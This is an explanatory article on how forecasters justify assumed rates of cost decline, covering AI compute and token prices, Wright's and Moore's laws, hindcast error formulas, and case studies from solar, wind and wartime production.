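# Justifying assumed cost declines in technology forecasts, including AI training and inference

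## What a cost-decline assumption is and what it does in a forecast

A cost-decline assumption is the part of a forecast that sets how fast something will get cheaper. Energy modellers make such assumptions about solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants when they estimate the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. AI forecasters make them about the computation used to train and run AI models. The assumption is often a single annual rate, such as 20%, which the forecaster applies to a starting cost year after year. Because the declines compound, forecasters who differ modestly on the rate can reach very different results.

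*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, assumes that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold yearly fall, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The researchers conclude that the mental work today's best AI systems can do only at great expense will probably become a cheap commodity, even if the systems gain no new abilities. They think this conclusion would hold despite an error of some orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The dollar figures, however, depend heavily on the assumed rate. After ten years, the same workload would still cost nearly $1 million if the cost halved each year, but ten cents if it fell tenfold each year.

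When a forecast compares a falling cost with a threshold, the assumed rate of decline determines when the cost crosses it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined when American firms would save money by replacing human labour with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. At the costs of the time, computer vision was cheaper for tasks that made up only 23% of the pay for visual tasks. The researchers then let system costs fall by 10%, 20% or 50% a year and held everything else fixed. This is a simple sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how much a forecast's result changes when its inputs change. Computer vision becomes cheaper than human labour for half of the tasks by 2026 if costs fall by 50% a year, but has still not reached half by 2042 if they fall by 10% a year.

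### What a rate must specify

A rate of cost decline means little unless the forecaster states what is getting cheaper, for whom and over which years. For example, in March 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that running a large language model (an AI system that works with text) with one trillion parameters would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a measure of its size. Gartner's unit is the token, a small piece of text that companies usually use to measure how much a model processes, and Gartner takes one token to be about four characters. A 90% fall over five years is equivalent to about 37% a year.

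Gartner also forecasts that models in 2030 will be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as the earliest models of similar size, which date from 2022. That means costs would fall by up to 44% a year over eight years. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods, but a reader who applied the faster rate from 2025 onwards would expect costs to fall eighteenfold by 2030 instead of tenfold.

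Gartner holds the size of the model constant, while other forecasters hold its ability constant, and this choice can change the estimated rate of decline severalfold on the same data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied list prices for AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that followed each model's own price fell by about 7% a year, while one that held ability constant, using a scale estimated from scores on standard tests (benchmarks), fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. The rates differ because new models enter the market at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpass, so buyers get more ability for their money although no existing model becomes much cheaper. The fixed-performance price is the lowest price on a given date for a given score or task result. The frontier price is the price of running the most capable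 models available on that date, and it can rise while the fixed-performance price falls sharply.

Cost, which is what a producer spends to make a unit, also differs from price, which is what a buyer pays and reflects the producer's margin or a subsidy. Producers seldom publish their costs, so analysts use prices instead, but Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, warn that prices reflect market conditions as well as innovation. Gartner expects AI providers to keep some of their savings, which would make prices fall more slowly than costs. Competition can make prices fall faster than costs. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent fall in AI prices, which has been faster than their fourfold rate, partly to price competition.

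The starting level deserves as much care as the rate of decline, especially when the decline is slow. If the true starting cost is ten times what the forecaster believes, a cost that falls fourfold a year will reach any given threshold 1.7 years later than forecast, while one that falls by a factor of 1.3 a year will reach it almost nine years later. For a technology that nobody yet sells, the forecaster also has to estimate the starting level, which is the cost of the first commercial unit (the "first-of-a-kind" cost).

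Finally, a forecaster has to say how long the decline lasts. It may end in a given calendar year or at a floor cost, below which the cost does not fall, for example because of raw materials. Without either, the projected cost keeps falling toward zero. The rate can also change as a product ages. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about half as fast, in percentage terms, two years after a model first reaches that level.

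### Annual decline, halving time and learning rate

If a cost falls by a factor of g each year, the annual decline is 1 − 1/g and the halving time is ln 2 / ln g years. A thousandfold fall takes ln 1,000 / ln g years.

| Yearly factor | Annual decline | Halving time | Thousandfold fall takes | $1 billion becomes, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 2.6 years | 26 years | $73 million |
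| 3 | 67% | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | $17,000 |
| 4 | 75% | 6 months | 5 years | $950 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.6 months | 3 years | 10 cents |

Cost declines of 80% and 90% a year look similar as percentages, but they are fivefold and tenfold falls, and after three years costs that started equal differ by a factor of eight. Percentage declines also cannot be added across periods. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell about 47% a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53% of the price, so four quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 8%, which is about a thirteenfold fall a year.

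Forecasters can also easily confuse a fall in cost with a rise in what a dollar buys. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, computation gets 23% cheaper, not 30%. Svanberg and colleagues assume that computing costs fall 22% a year, but their formula divides those costs by 1.22 each year, which is a fall of 18%. The error probably matters little to their totals, because engineering and data make up more of them than computing does. Over twenty years, though, it would make computing costs almost three times too high.

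Annual rates relate cost to the calendar. The main alternative relates it to production. An experience curve is a plot or formula that relates a technology's unit cost to the cumulative number of units produced. Wright's law, which takes its name from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, is the hypothesis that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

C = C₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was x₀, and the exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes the curve from the law, because a plot of cost against production can have any shape. Under the law, every doubling of x multiplies cost by the same number, 2^(−b), which analysts call the progress ratio. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as the percentage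 by which cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). A progress ratio of 0.8 is a learning rate of 20%.

To turn a learning rate into an annual rate of cost decline, a forecaster must also assume how fast cumulative production will grow. A learning rate of 20% means that b is about 0.32. If cumulative production grows 30% a year, cost is multiplied each year by 1.3^(−0.32), or about 0.92, a decline of roughly 8% a year. If growth slows to 10%, cost falls only about 3% a year. At this learning rate, a thousandfold fall in cost would take about 31 doublings of cumulative production, or roughly two-billionfold growth. Very large cost declines are therefore hard to get from an ordinary learning rate unless the technology starts from tiny volumes.

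The generalised form of Moore's law assumes that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, without reference to production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that data cannot distinguish it from Wright's law when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. In logarithms, the annual decline in cost is then b times the growth rate of cumulative production. The two laws give different forecasts when that growth speeds up or slows down. A forecaster who expects existing trends to continue can work from the date alone, but a government that wants to know how much a subsidy for extra production would lower costs needs Wright's law. Its estimate is valid only if production causes the fall in cost.

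### AI cost as a product

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is the computation that runs it. Researchers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The computing cost of either is the price per FLOP multiplied by the number of FLOP needed.

Each term can fall on its own. Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys, improves when chips get better or cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) names these two as the primary reasons why training a model to a given performance gets cheaper. Since cost is a product, the yearly factors multiply. Genewein and colleagues estimate 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms,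 which gives 4.5, and they round this down to their fourfold fall. They also estimate that effective compute, physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, grows about tenfold a year. Using that figure as a cost decline would overstate the decline, because it includes growth in hardware spending of about 2.5 times a year, which does not make training cheaper.

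An error in the amount of computation needed distorts a cost forecast as much as a proportionally equal error in its price. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the hourly cost of running a human-equivalent AI system for different amounts and prices of computation. If a dollar buys ten times as much computation as in 2023, a system that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second costs about $30 an hour, and one that needs 10²⁰ costs about $30,000.

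For a user of AI, the cost of a task is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a better result takes a hundred times as much inference, that result costs ten times as much as the old one. Gartner estimates that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If the price of a token fell tenfold, switching from a chatbot to an agent would therefore leave the cost of a task at between half and three times its old level. By August 2026 Gartner (2026) was predicting that inference costs per agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028. Its forecast of a steep fall in costs is per token rather than per workflow.

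Computation is also only part of what an AI system costs. Svanberg and colleagues tried a version of their model with free computing, free data and a small engineering team. Machines were then cheaper than workers for tasks that account for 49% of the pay for visual tasks, up from 23%, but the remaining engineering cost was enough to rule out much of the rest. As one component gets cheaper, its share of the total cost shrinks, and further declines depend more on the components whose costs fall more slowly.

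### Four grounds for a rate

Forecasters justify an assumed rate of cost decline by extrapolating past costs, explaining what will make costs fall, drawing analogies with other technologies, or citing expert judgement. Many combine these methods, and each needs its own evidence.

A forecaster who extrapolates takes the rate of decline from the technology's own cost record. They must show that the record measures the same unit and quality as the forecast, and that the conditions behind the past decline will continue. They should also show that the method would have worked in the past. Lafond and colleagues ran this kind of test on 51 products and technologies by fitting their model to a few years of data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. They gave the model the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster using Wright's law would have to predict.

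A causal explanation of a cost decline starts with the parts of the cost. In what Gambhir and colleagues call an engineering assessment, analysts divide a technology's cost into items such as materials, capital equipment and financing, and ask how particular technical changes would affect each. To defend a rate of decline this way, a forecaster has to show which change will lower which item, by how much and by when. Gartner's March announcement lists better chips, better model design and fuller use of hardware among the reasons for its 90% fall, but it doesn't give the size of each effect, which a causal defence of the rate would need.

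When a technology has little or no record of its own, modellers often reason by analogy and borrow aggregate rates of cost decline from other technologies, according to *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves*, the National Academies' summary of a workshop on energy and climate models. Cost reductions of 10% to 30% per doubling of cumulative production are typical. A modeller who borrows a rate must show that the two technologies are alike in the features that govern how fast costs fall, such as the size of a unit or how far producers can standardise it. The comparison group must also include technologies that failed or grew more expensive.

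Experts can draw on knowledge that isn't in any cost series, including knowledge of breakthroughs that would end an old trend. In a formal elicitation, researchers ask experts for a cost range, often a median with a 10th and a 90th percentile, and ask what could push the cost outside it. The researchers must show that the experts know the technology and its market, that the question defines the cost exactly, and that the procedure counters known biases such as overconfidence. The answers also depend on the conditions stated in the question. Gambhir and colleagues point out that most energy elicitations ask how costs would respond to research funding and leave out the effect of deployment.

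A forecaster may have none of these grounds and say so. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) projects the emissions of AI video generation to 2030. It assumes that efficiency improves by about 10% a year and calls this choice arbitrary. It also calculates that, with demand growing as in its main scenario, efficiency would have to improve by about 75% a year to keep emissions at their 2026 level. Even 30% a year, the fastest rate it tests, leaves emissions 27.5 times higher. A forecaster can likewise calculate how fast a cost would have to fall for a conclusion to hold, and then look for evidence that it could fall that fast.

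## Extrapolating past costs and measuring the error

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that airframes became cheaper to make as cumulative output rose. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that military planners had already been working with similar ideas for at least a decade. Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve, which was sensible because a plot of cost against output does not show what made the cost fall.

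Wright's original relationship concerned the average cost of all the units made so far, whereas most later studies use the cost of the latest units. In *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the US Government Accountability Office gives an example with a 10% fall per doubling. If the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81, so the second ten average $80 and the next twenty $72. Both series fall by 10% per doubling, but the latest units are always cheaper than the running average. A forecaster who confuses the two will therefore start from the wrong cost, even if the rate of decline is right.

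A law may fit old data well and still forecast badly. Researchers test for this by hindcasting. They fit the law to the data up to some past year, compare its forecasts with the costs that followed, and repeat this for each year with enough data before and after it. They usually measure the error in logarithms, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two counts the same whether the true cost is $1 or $1,000, and whether the forecast was too high or too low.

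### Six laws on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to compare six proposed laws. It covered 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
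| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore (generalised) | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Dropped because of large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's law fitted past costs well but forecast future costs badly, the usual sign of overfitting. Time and cumulative production tend to rise together, so a regression that includes both has little information for separating their effects, and noise in the data can determine how much it attributes to each. The differences among the other five laws were modest. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much across technologies as across laws, so a forecaster has more to gain from knowing how erratic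 a technology's costs are than from choosing the best law.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed almost equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case, which makes the two laws equivalent. Nagy and colleagues checked this by estimating Wright's exponent directly and also calculating it from the rates at which cost fell and cumulative production grew. The two values agreed closely across the 62 technologies.

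Lafond and colleagues explain that cumulative production grows smoothly because one good or bad year changes a large running total only slightly. If production grows about 10% a year, their formula implies that growth in the total is less than a quarter as volatile as growth in production. This smoothness makes Wright's law hard to test, since only uneven growth can separate the effect of production from the passage of time. In their hindcasts, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and a forecaster who has to guess future production could easily lose that advantage.

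### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They start from the natural logarithm of cost, y, and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock n(t) is random, and its standard deviation K is the technology's yearly volatility. Earlier studies usually fitted a trend line, which treats a year of unusually high cost as a temporary departure from the trend. In a random walk, the shocks last because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost.

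To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes, multiplies the average by τ and adds the result to the latest value of y. This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate, and since they are independent their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster has also only estimated the drift, with a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Together these give

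error variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when the forecast horizon, τ, is longer than the historical record, m.

Suppose K is 0.15, roughly the volatility of solar module prices, and the forecast is for ten years ahead. With 20 observed yearly changes, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34. Its square root is 0.58, and e^0.58 is about 1.8, so the true cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast. With only five observed changes, the factor is 2.3. The table gives these one-standard-deviation factors for other horizons and for a volatility of 0.40, close to that of computer memory chips.

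| Volatility K | Observed changes m | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 13 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 55 |

The lower rows matter for technologies whose costs fall fast. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility (K) rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic decline. A cost that falls by 40% a year would typically have a volatility of about 0.40. At that level, a short record like that of AI prices leaves a very wide range of possible costs after ten years.

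Faster declines make a future cost much harder to predict, but not the date at which it will reach a threshold, because a faster decline makes up for an error sooner. With 20 observed changes, a typical error in a forecast ten years ahead equals about three years of progress for a cost that falls 40% a year, and a little under four years for one that falls 10% a year.

The simple formula leaves out two things that widen the range. First, the forecaster has to estimate K as well as the drift, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.12 for 20 observed changes but 2 for five. Second, yearly changes can be autocorrelated, meaning that a year with an unusually large fall tends to follow another such year. Farmer and Lafond represent this with a parameter θ. They found that θ = 0.63 brought the predicted errors into line with the observed ones, and this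 value nearly doubles the variance for long records and horizons. Both corrections together raise the factors in the worked example from 1.8 to about 2.3 with 20 observed changes, and from 2.3 to about 4.5 with five, although the corrected formula is only approximate for a record as short as five changes.

They tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. With θ at 0.63, the errors grew with the horizon much as predicted. The test was not wholly independent, because they chose θ to match the size of the errors, and averaging the values estimated separately for each technology would have given only about 0.25. Still, a single value of θ matched the errors at nearly all of the 20 horizons, which fitting it to the errors did not guarantee. Beyond about eleven years, actual progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few of their records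 were long enough to test this.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, which had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They forecast that the price, $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, would keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

They also showed how to compare a technology's falling cost with that of a competing technology. If the competing technology cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and does not improve, modules have an even chance of being cheaper after about eleven years. Volatility in the competing technology's cost widens the range of plausible crossing dates but does not change the middle of the range.

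The forecast can now be checked ten years out. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that modules cost about $0.26 per watt in 2023, in 2020 dollars, which is roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The 2015 parameters imply a median of $0.30 for that year and a one-standard-deviation range from about $0.15 to $0.63. The forecast was good, though slightly too cautious. But because the range spans a factor of more than four, the actual cost falling within it is weak evidence for the method compared with the thousands of hindcasts.

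Nagy and colleagues had earlier forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The central forecast falls by two-thirds over the decade, but the upper end of the range hardly changes. Someone who needed to be fairly sure of cheap solar power could not have relied much on the central forecast.

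### Unbiased in logarithms, too low in money

Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, tested Wright's law on 12 technologies and measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. One doubling typically took two to six years. The forecast errors were roughly symmetrical and centred near zero in logarithms but not in money, where actual costs were on average higher than forecast.

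Both results can hold at once. Suppose a forecaster expects a cost of $1, and the true cost is equally likely to be $2 or 50 cents. The two errors cancel in logarithms, but the average outcome is $1.25. More generally, if the logarithmic errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average cost is e^(s²/2) times the median. In the worked example above, before corrections, the average is 18% higher than the median with 20 observed changes and 40% higher with five.

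A forecaster should therefore say whether a projected cost is a median or an average. The median suits a question such as whether solar power will probably undercut coal by 2030. A government that plans to buy a fixed amount of a technology needs the average, because high-cost outcomes would add more to its bill than low-cost outcomes would save. Extending a line fitted to the logarithms of past costs and converting the result back to dollars gives a median. A modeller who treats that figure as an average will overstate the expected savings.

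Small errors in forecasting cost can also produce large errors in quantities calculated from it. Alberth calculated the "learning investment" in a technology, the total extra amount buyers pay before it becomes as cheap as the established alternative. For Brazilian ethanol, buyers had already paid about 70% of this sum before the experience curve could predict the total to within a factor of ten. For gas-fired power plants that also use their waste heat to generate electricity, forecasts of electricity cost two doublings ahead were never more than 18% off, yet some predictions of the learning investment were again wrong by a factor of ten or more. The total depends on when the technology's cost line crosses the alternative's, and because the lines are nearly parallel, a slight change in slope can move the crossing a long way. An 18% error is also nearly as large as the entire decline in cost,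 which was only about a fifth over 16 years.

### The technologies that are missing

All of these tests draw on technologies that did fairly well. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which excludes any product that failed sooner. Alberth used only technologies that were still growing and acknowledges that all 12 had achieved some success. Lafond and colleagues took their data from experience curves in the published literature and warn of a strong sample bias. They think the same bias almost surely affected the early studies that made a 20% learning rate look normal.

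Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these had not improved by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement on each technology's full record, which a forecaster in the middle of the period would not have had. A forecaster in 1970, for example, could not have known to exclude nuclear power for its later rise in cost.

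The selection of successful technologies makes the average rate of decline in these databases less reliable as a guide than the error formula. The random-walk model can extrapolate both rising and falling costs, so its error formula may also hold for the missing technologies, but the main hindcasts do not test this. When Farmer and Lafond removed half of the 53 technologies at random, errors still grew in the same pattern. This suggests that no single technology had much influence on the result, but every random half comes from the same group of successes. The average rate of decline describes technologies that got cheaper and lasted long enough for someone to record it, so a forecaster who applies it to a new technology assumes that the technology will succeed.

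### The choice of start date

In the random-walk model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out. If a shortage makes the last cost 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, a record of ten yearly changes will understate the annual decline by nearly two percentage points. The forecast will also start from the inflated cost.

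Solar prices had risen shortly before 2009 because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to the whole record, so their forecast dropped sharply back to the line in its first year. A random-walk forecast would have started from the high price. Prices did fall steeply after 2009, and the trend line was more accurate. But across many technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, particularly at short horizons.

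Even decades of price data leave the rate of decline uncertain. Farmer and Lafond estimated solar's yearly logarithmic decline at 0.10 from 34 years of prices, while Lafond and colleagues estimated it at 0.12 from 41 years. After three decades, costs projected at these two rates differ by a factor of nearly two.

Forecasters disagree about how much past data to use. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank steadily as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 yearly changes, which favours using all of it. Alberth found that forecasts with more data were less biased but more scattered, and considered the result inconclusive. Giving extra weight to recent years also reduced the bias and increased the scatter. It improved the forecasts for Brazilian ethanol, whose costs later fell faster than the early data suggested, but worsened those for gas plants. Because the evidence is mixed, a forecaster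 who uses only part of a record should also show the rates from other start dates, so that readers can see how much the rate depends on the choice of years.

Wright's law has an additional problem with start dates because production records seldom go back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing early production by assuming that output grew at its later average rate. For slow-growing products, this correction is large and the resulting learning rates can look absurd. The cost of neoprene rubber fell by about 2% a year while its estimated cumulative production grew by 1.5% a year, which implies a learning rate of 63%. At that growth rate, cumulative production would take 46 years to double, but the record covers only 13 years.

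### Changes of trend

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* warns that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially. A long decline can also reverse. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several such breaks, and that the measured errors already include their effect. This is a reasonable defence of the method for a typical technology. It is less useful to a forecaster with a specific reason to expect a break, such as a new manufacturing process or safety rule, because the error formula doesn't account for that knowledge.

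A break in a cost trend is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Using solar prices up to 2003, Alberth found that the learning rate had fallen but could not tell whether the change was permanent. It turned out to be temporary. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that module costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. A forecaster who gave most weight to the latest data in 2003 would have projected the slowdown forward and missed the recovery.

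Dividing a cost into parts can reveal a change before it appears in the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer assembled about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. They separated the cost of the main equipment (the solar module or wind turbine) from the "balance of system", which covers all other equipment, installation and permits. For solar, both costs have fallen by about 12% a year. For wind, turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but balance-of-system costs have not fallen.

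If turbines and the rest of a wind farm's construction each make up half of its cost today, the total falls by 2% a year. After thirty years of the same trends, turbines would make up less than a quarter of the total, which would then be falling by less than 1% a year. A single rate fitted to the total would miss this slowdown. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about $35, while solar power falls to about $8.

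The $8 figure comes from Moore's law. If solar and wind kept growing at their current exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. In plausible energy transition scenarios, Wright's law therefore gives a higher median solar cost, of $12 to $15 in 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast and regard the choice between the two laws as an open question. The hindcasts cannot show which law is better, because nearly all of them come from periods when production was still growing exponentially.

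## Why costs fall and what stops them

A government can use a learning rate to predict what a subsidy will achieve only if production itself makes costs fall. In *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, Yeh and Rubin (2011) sort the usual explanations of falling costs into changes in production (such as practised workers and larger factories), changes in the product, and changes in input prices. Cumulative production is at best a proxy for all of these.

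### What a fitted learning rate absorbs

Lower prices raise sales, so an experience curve partly reflects the effect of cost on production, though analysts usually read it as evidence that production lowers cost. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as better materials from another industry. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that a fitted learning rate combines these effects.

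His model starts with Wright's law and adds outside progress, which lowers cost at a rate a each year whatever the producers do:

C = C₀x^(−b)e^(−at)

Demand grows at a rate d each year when prices stay the same, and it rises by ε percent for every 1% fall in price. If price equals cost and production grows steadily, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will not find the true exponent b. The analyst will find

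β = (a + bd)/(d + aε)

Suppose outside progress lowers cost by 3% a year, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 1. If production has no effect on cost, the analyst still finds a learning rate of 15%. If the true learning rate is 10%, the analyst finds 21%. If demand grows by only 5% a year, the estimate rises to 28%, although the true rate is still 10%.

In this formula the bias comes from outside progress, because β equals b when a is zero. Elastic demand can add to the bias when costs fluctuate, because a chance fall in cost raises sales. Thompson simulated products whose cost depended only on time and random disturbances, and the usual regressions still found an effect of experience.

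A biased learning rate can forecast well as long as outside progress and demand growth continue, because it already includes both. It fails to predict the effect of deliberately changing production. In the example with a true rate of 10%, a subsidy that brought forward a doubling of cumulative production would cut cost by 10%, not the 21% that the biased rate predicts. Nordhaus told the National Academies workshop that models with built-in learning can therefore underestimate the cost of extra output and allocate too much investment to the technologies assumed to have learning.

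A cost forecast also depends on which production it counts. Nordhaus cited a study of semiconductors by Irwin and Klenow, which found that learning was three times as strong within firms as across them, and that experience with one generation of chips had no significant effect on the next. A forecaster who adds up worldwide production over several generations of a product assumes that knowledge passes freely between firms and between generations.

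### A wartime experiment

To separate the effect of production on costs from that of time, researchers need a case where demand does not respond to cost and production does not grow steadily. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that American military production in the Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Production rose very fast, levelled off and then fell.

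Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. A high current rate of output cannot explain the later fall in labour. Either cumulative production or the passage of time can, so the researchers pooled many products with different production schedules to separate these explanations.

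They assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft built at particular plants. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The third has indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated the effect of cumulative production alone, then added a time trend to capture outside progress. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

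| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Including time in the regression lowers the learning rate in all three cases, as Nordhaus's argument implies. The uncorrected rate overstates the effect of doubling cumulative production by about 15% for labour hours and by more than 70% for the other two measures. Production still has a sizeable effect after the correction, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered in roughly similar proportions.

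The equal split is only approximate. The effect of experience on contract prices is not statistically significant once the regression includes time, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much manufacturers had produced before the war. For aircraft they used 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, and they applied the same ratio to every model. Under other assumptions time's share is often larger, though they could not get it above about 70% without using implausible figures.

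Labour hours are only one part of cost, and they may have fallen partly because factories installed more machinery. Products also varied a great deal. The price index for the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, rose, and the pooled estimate excludes it. Most factories made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas a modern experience curve often covers a series of different designs. The results therefore support the view that extra demand can lower costs, but they do not provide a learning rate for solar panels or batteries.

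These regressions also don't show how production lowers costs, because experience stands for everything that grows with a product's own output, including research and investment.

### Dividing a decline among its causes

Researchers can separate the causes of a cost decline by writing cost as a formula of quantities that engineers measure. Suppose each square metre of a solar panel costs $100 and produces 100 watts, or $1 per watt. Cheaper materials then halve the cost per square metre and the output doubles, so the panel costs 25 cents per watt. An analyst who counts the cheaper materials first will credit them with 50 cents of the saving and the higher output with 25 cents. Counting in the opposite order swaps the two figures.

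Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, use a method that does not depend on the order. They multiply the logarithmic change in each variable by a representative cost for the period:

C̃ = (C₂ − C₁)/(ln C₂ − ln C₁)

In the example, C̃ is 54 cents and both variables changed by a factor of two, so each contributes 0.54 × ln 2, or 37.5 cents, and together they account for the whole saving of 75 cents. When a cost has several components, the researchers do this for each component and add the results.

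Their formula for a solar module adds the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, and divides the total by the power output of the modules that pass inspection. They assume that factory costs per module fall by about 17% when a plant doubles in size, a figure they derived from two plant sizes in a 1997 source. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt, in 2015 dollars. The table shows how much of the decline they attribute to each variable.

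| Variable | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Amount of silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield (share of output without faults) | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

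The last column mostly reflects the years before 2001, when 89% of the cost decline, measured in dollars, took place. In percentage terms, costs fell faster after 2001, by about 11% a year compared with 9% before. The typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of annual output over those later years, and plant size became the largest single cause of the decline. A forecaster who assumed that each cause would keep its share from the whole period would have missed this change.

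Kavlak and colleagues then assign each variable to a broader cause. They attribute 59% of the decline to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeating routine production. Government policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, could still have caused about 60% of the decline, because a larger market encourages companies to build bigger plants and do more research. That estimate assumes that private research produced half of the decline attributed to research. If private research had contributed nothing, these policies would account for roughly a third of the total decline.

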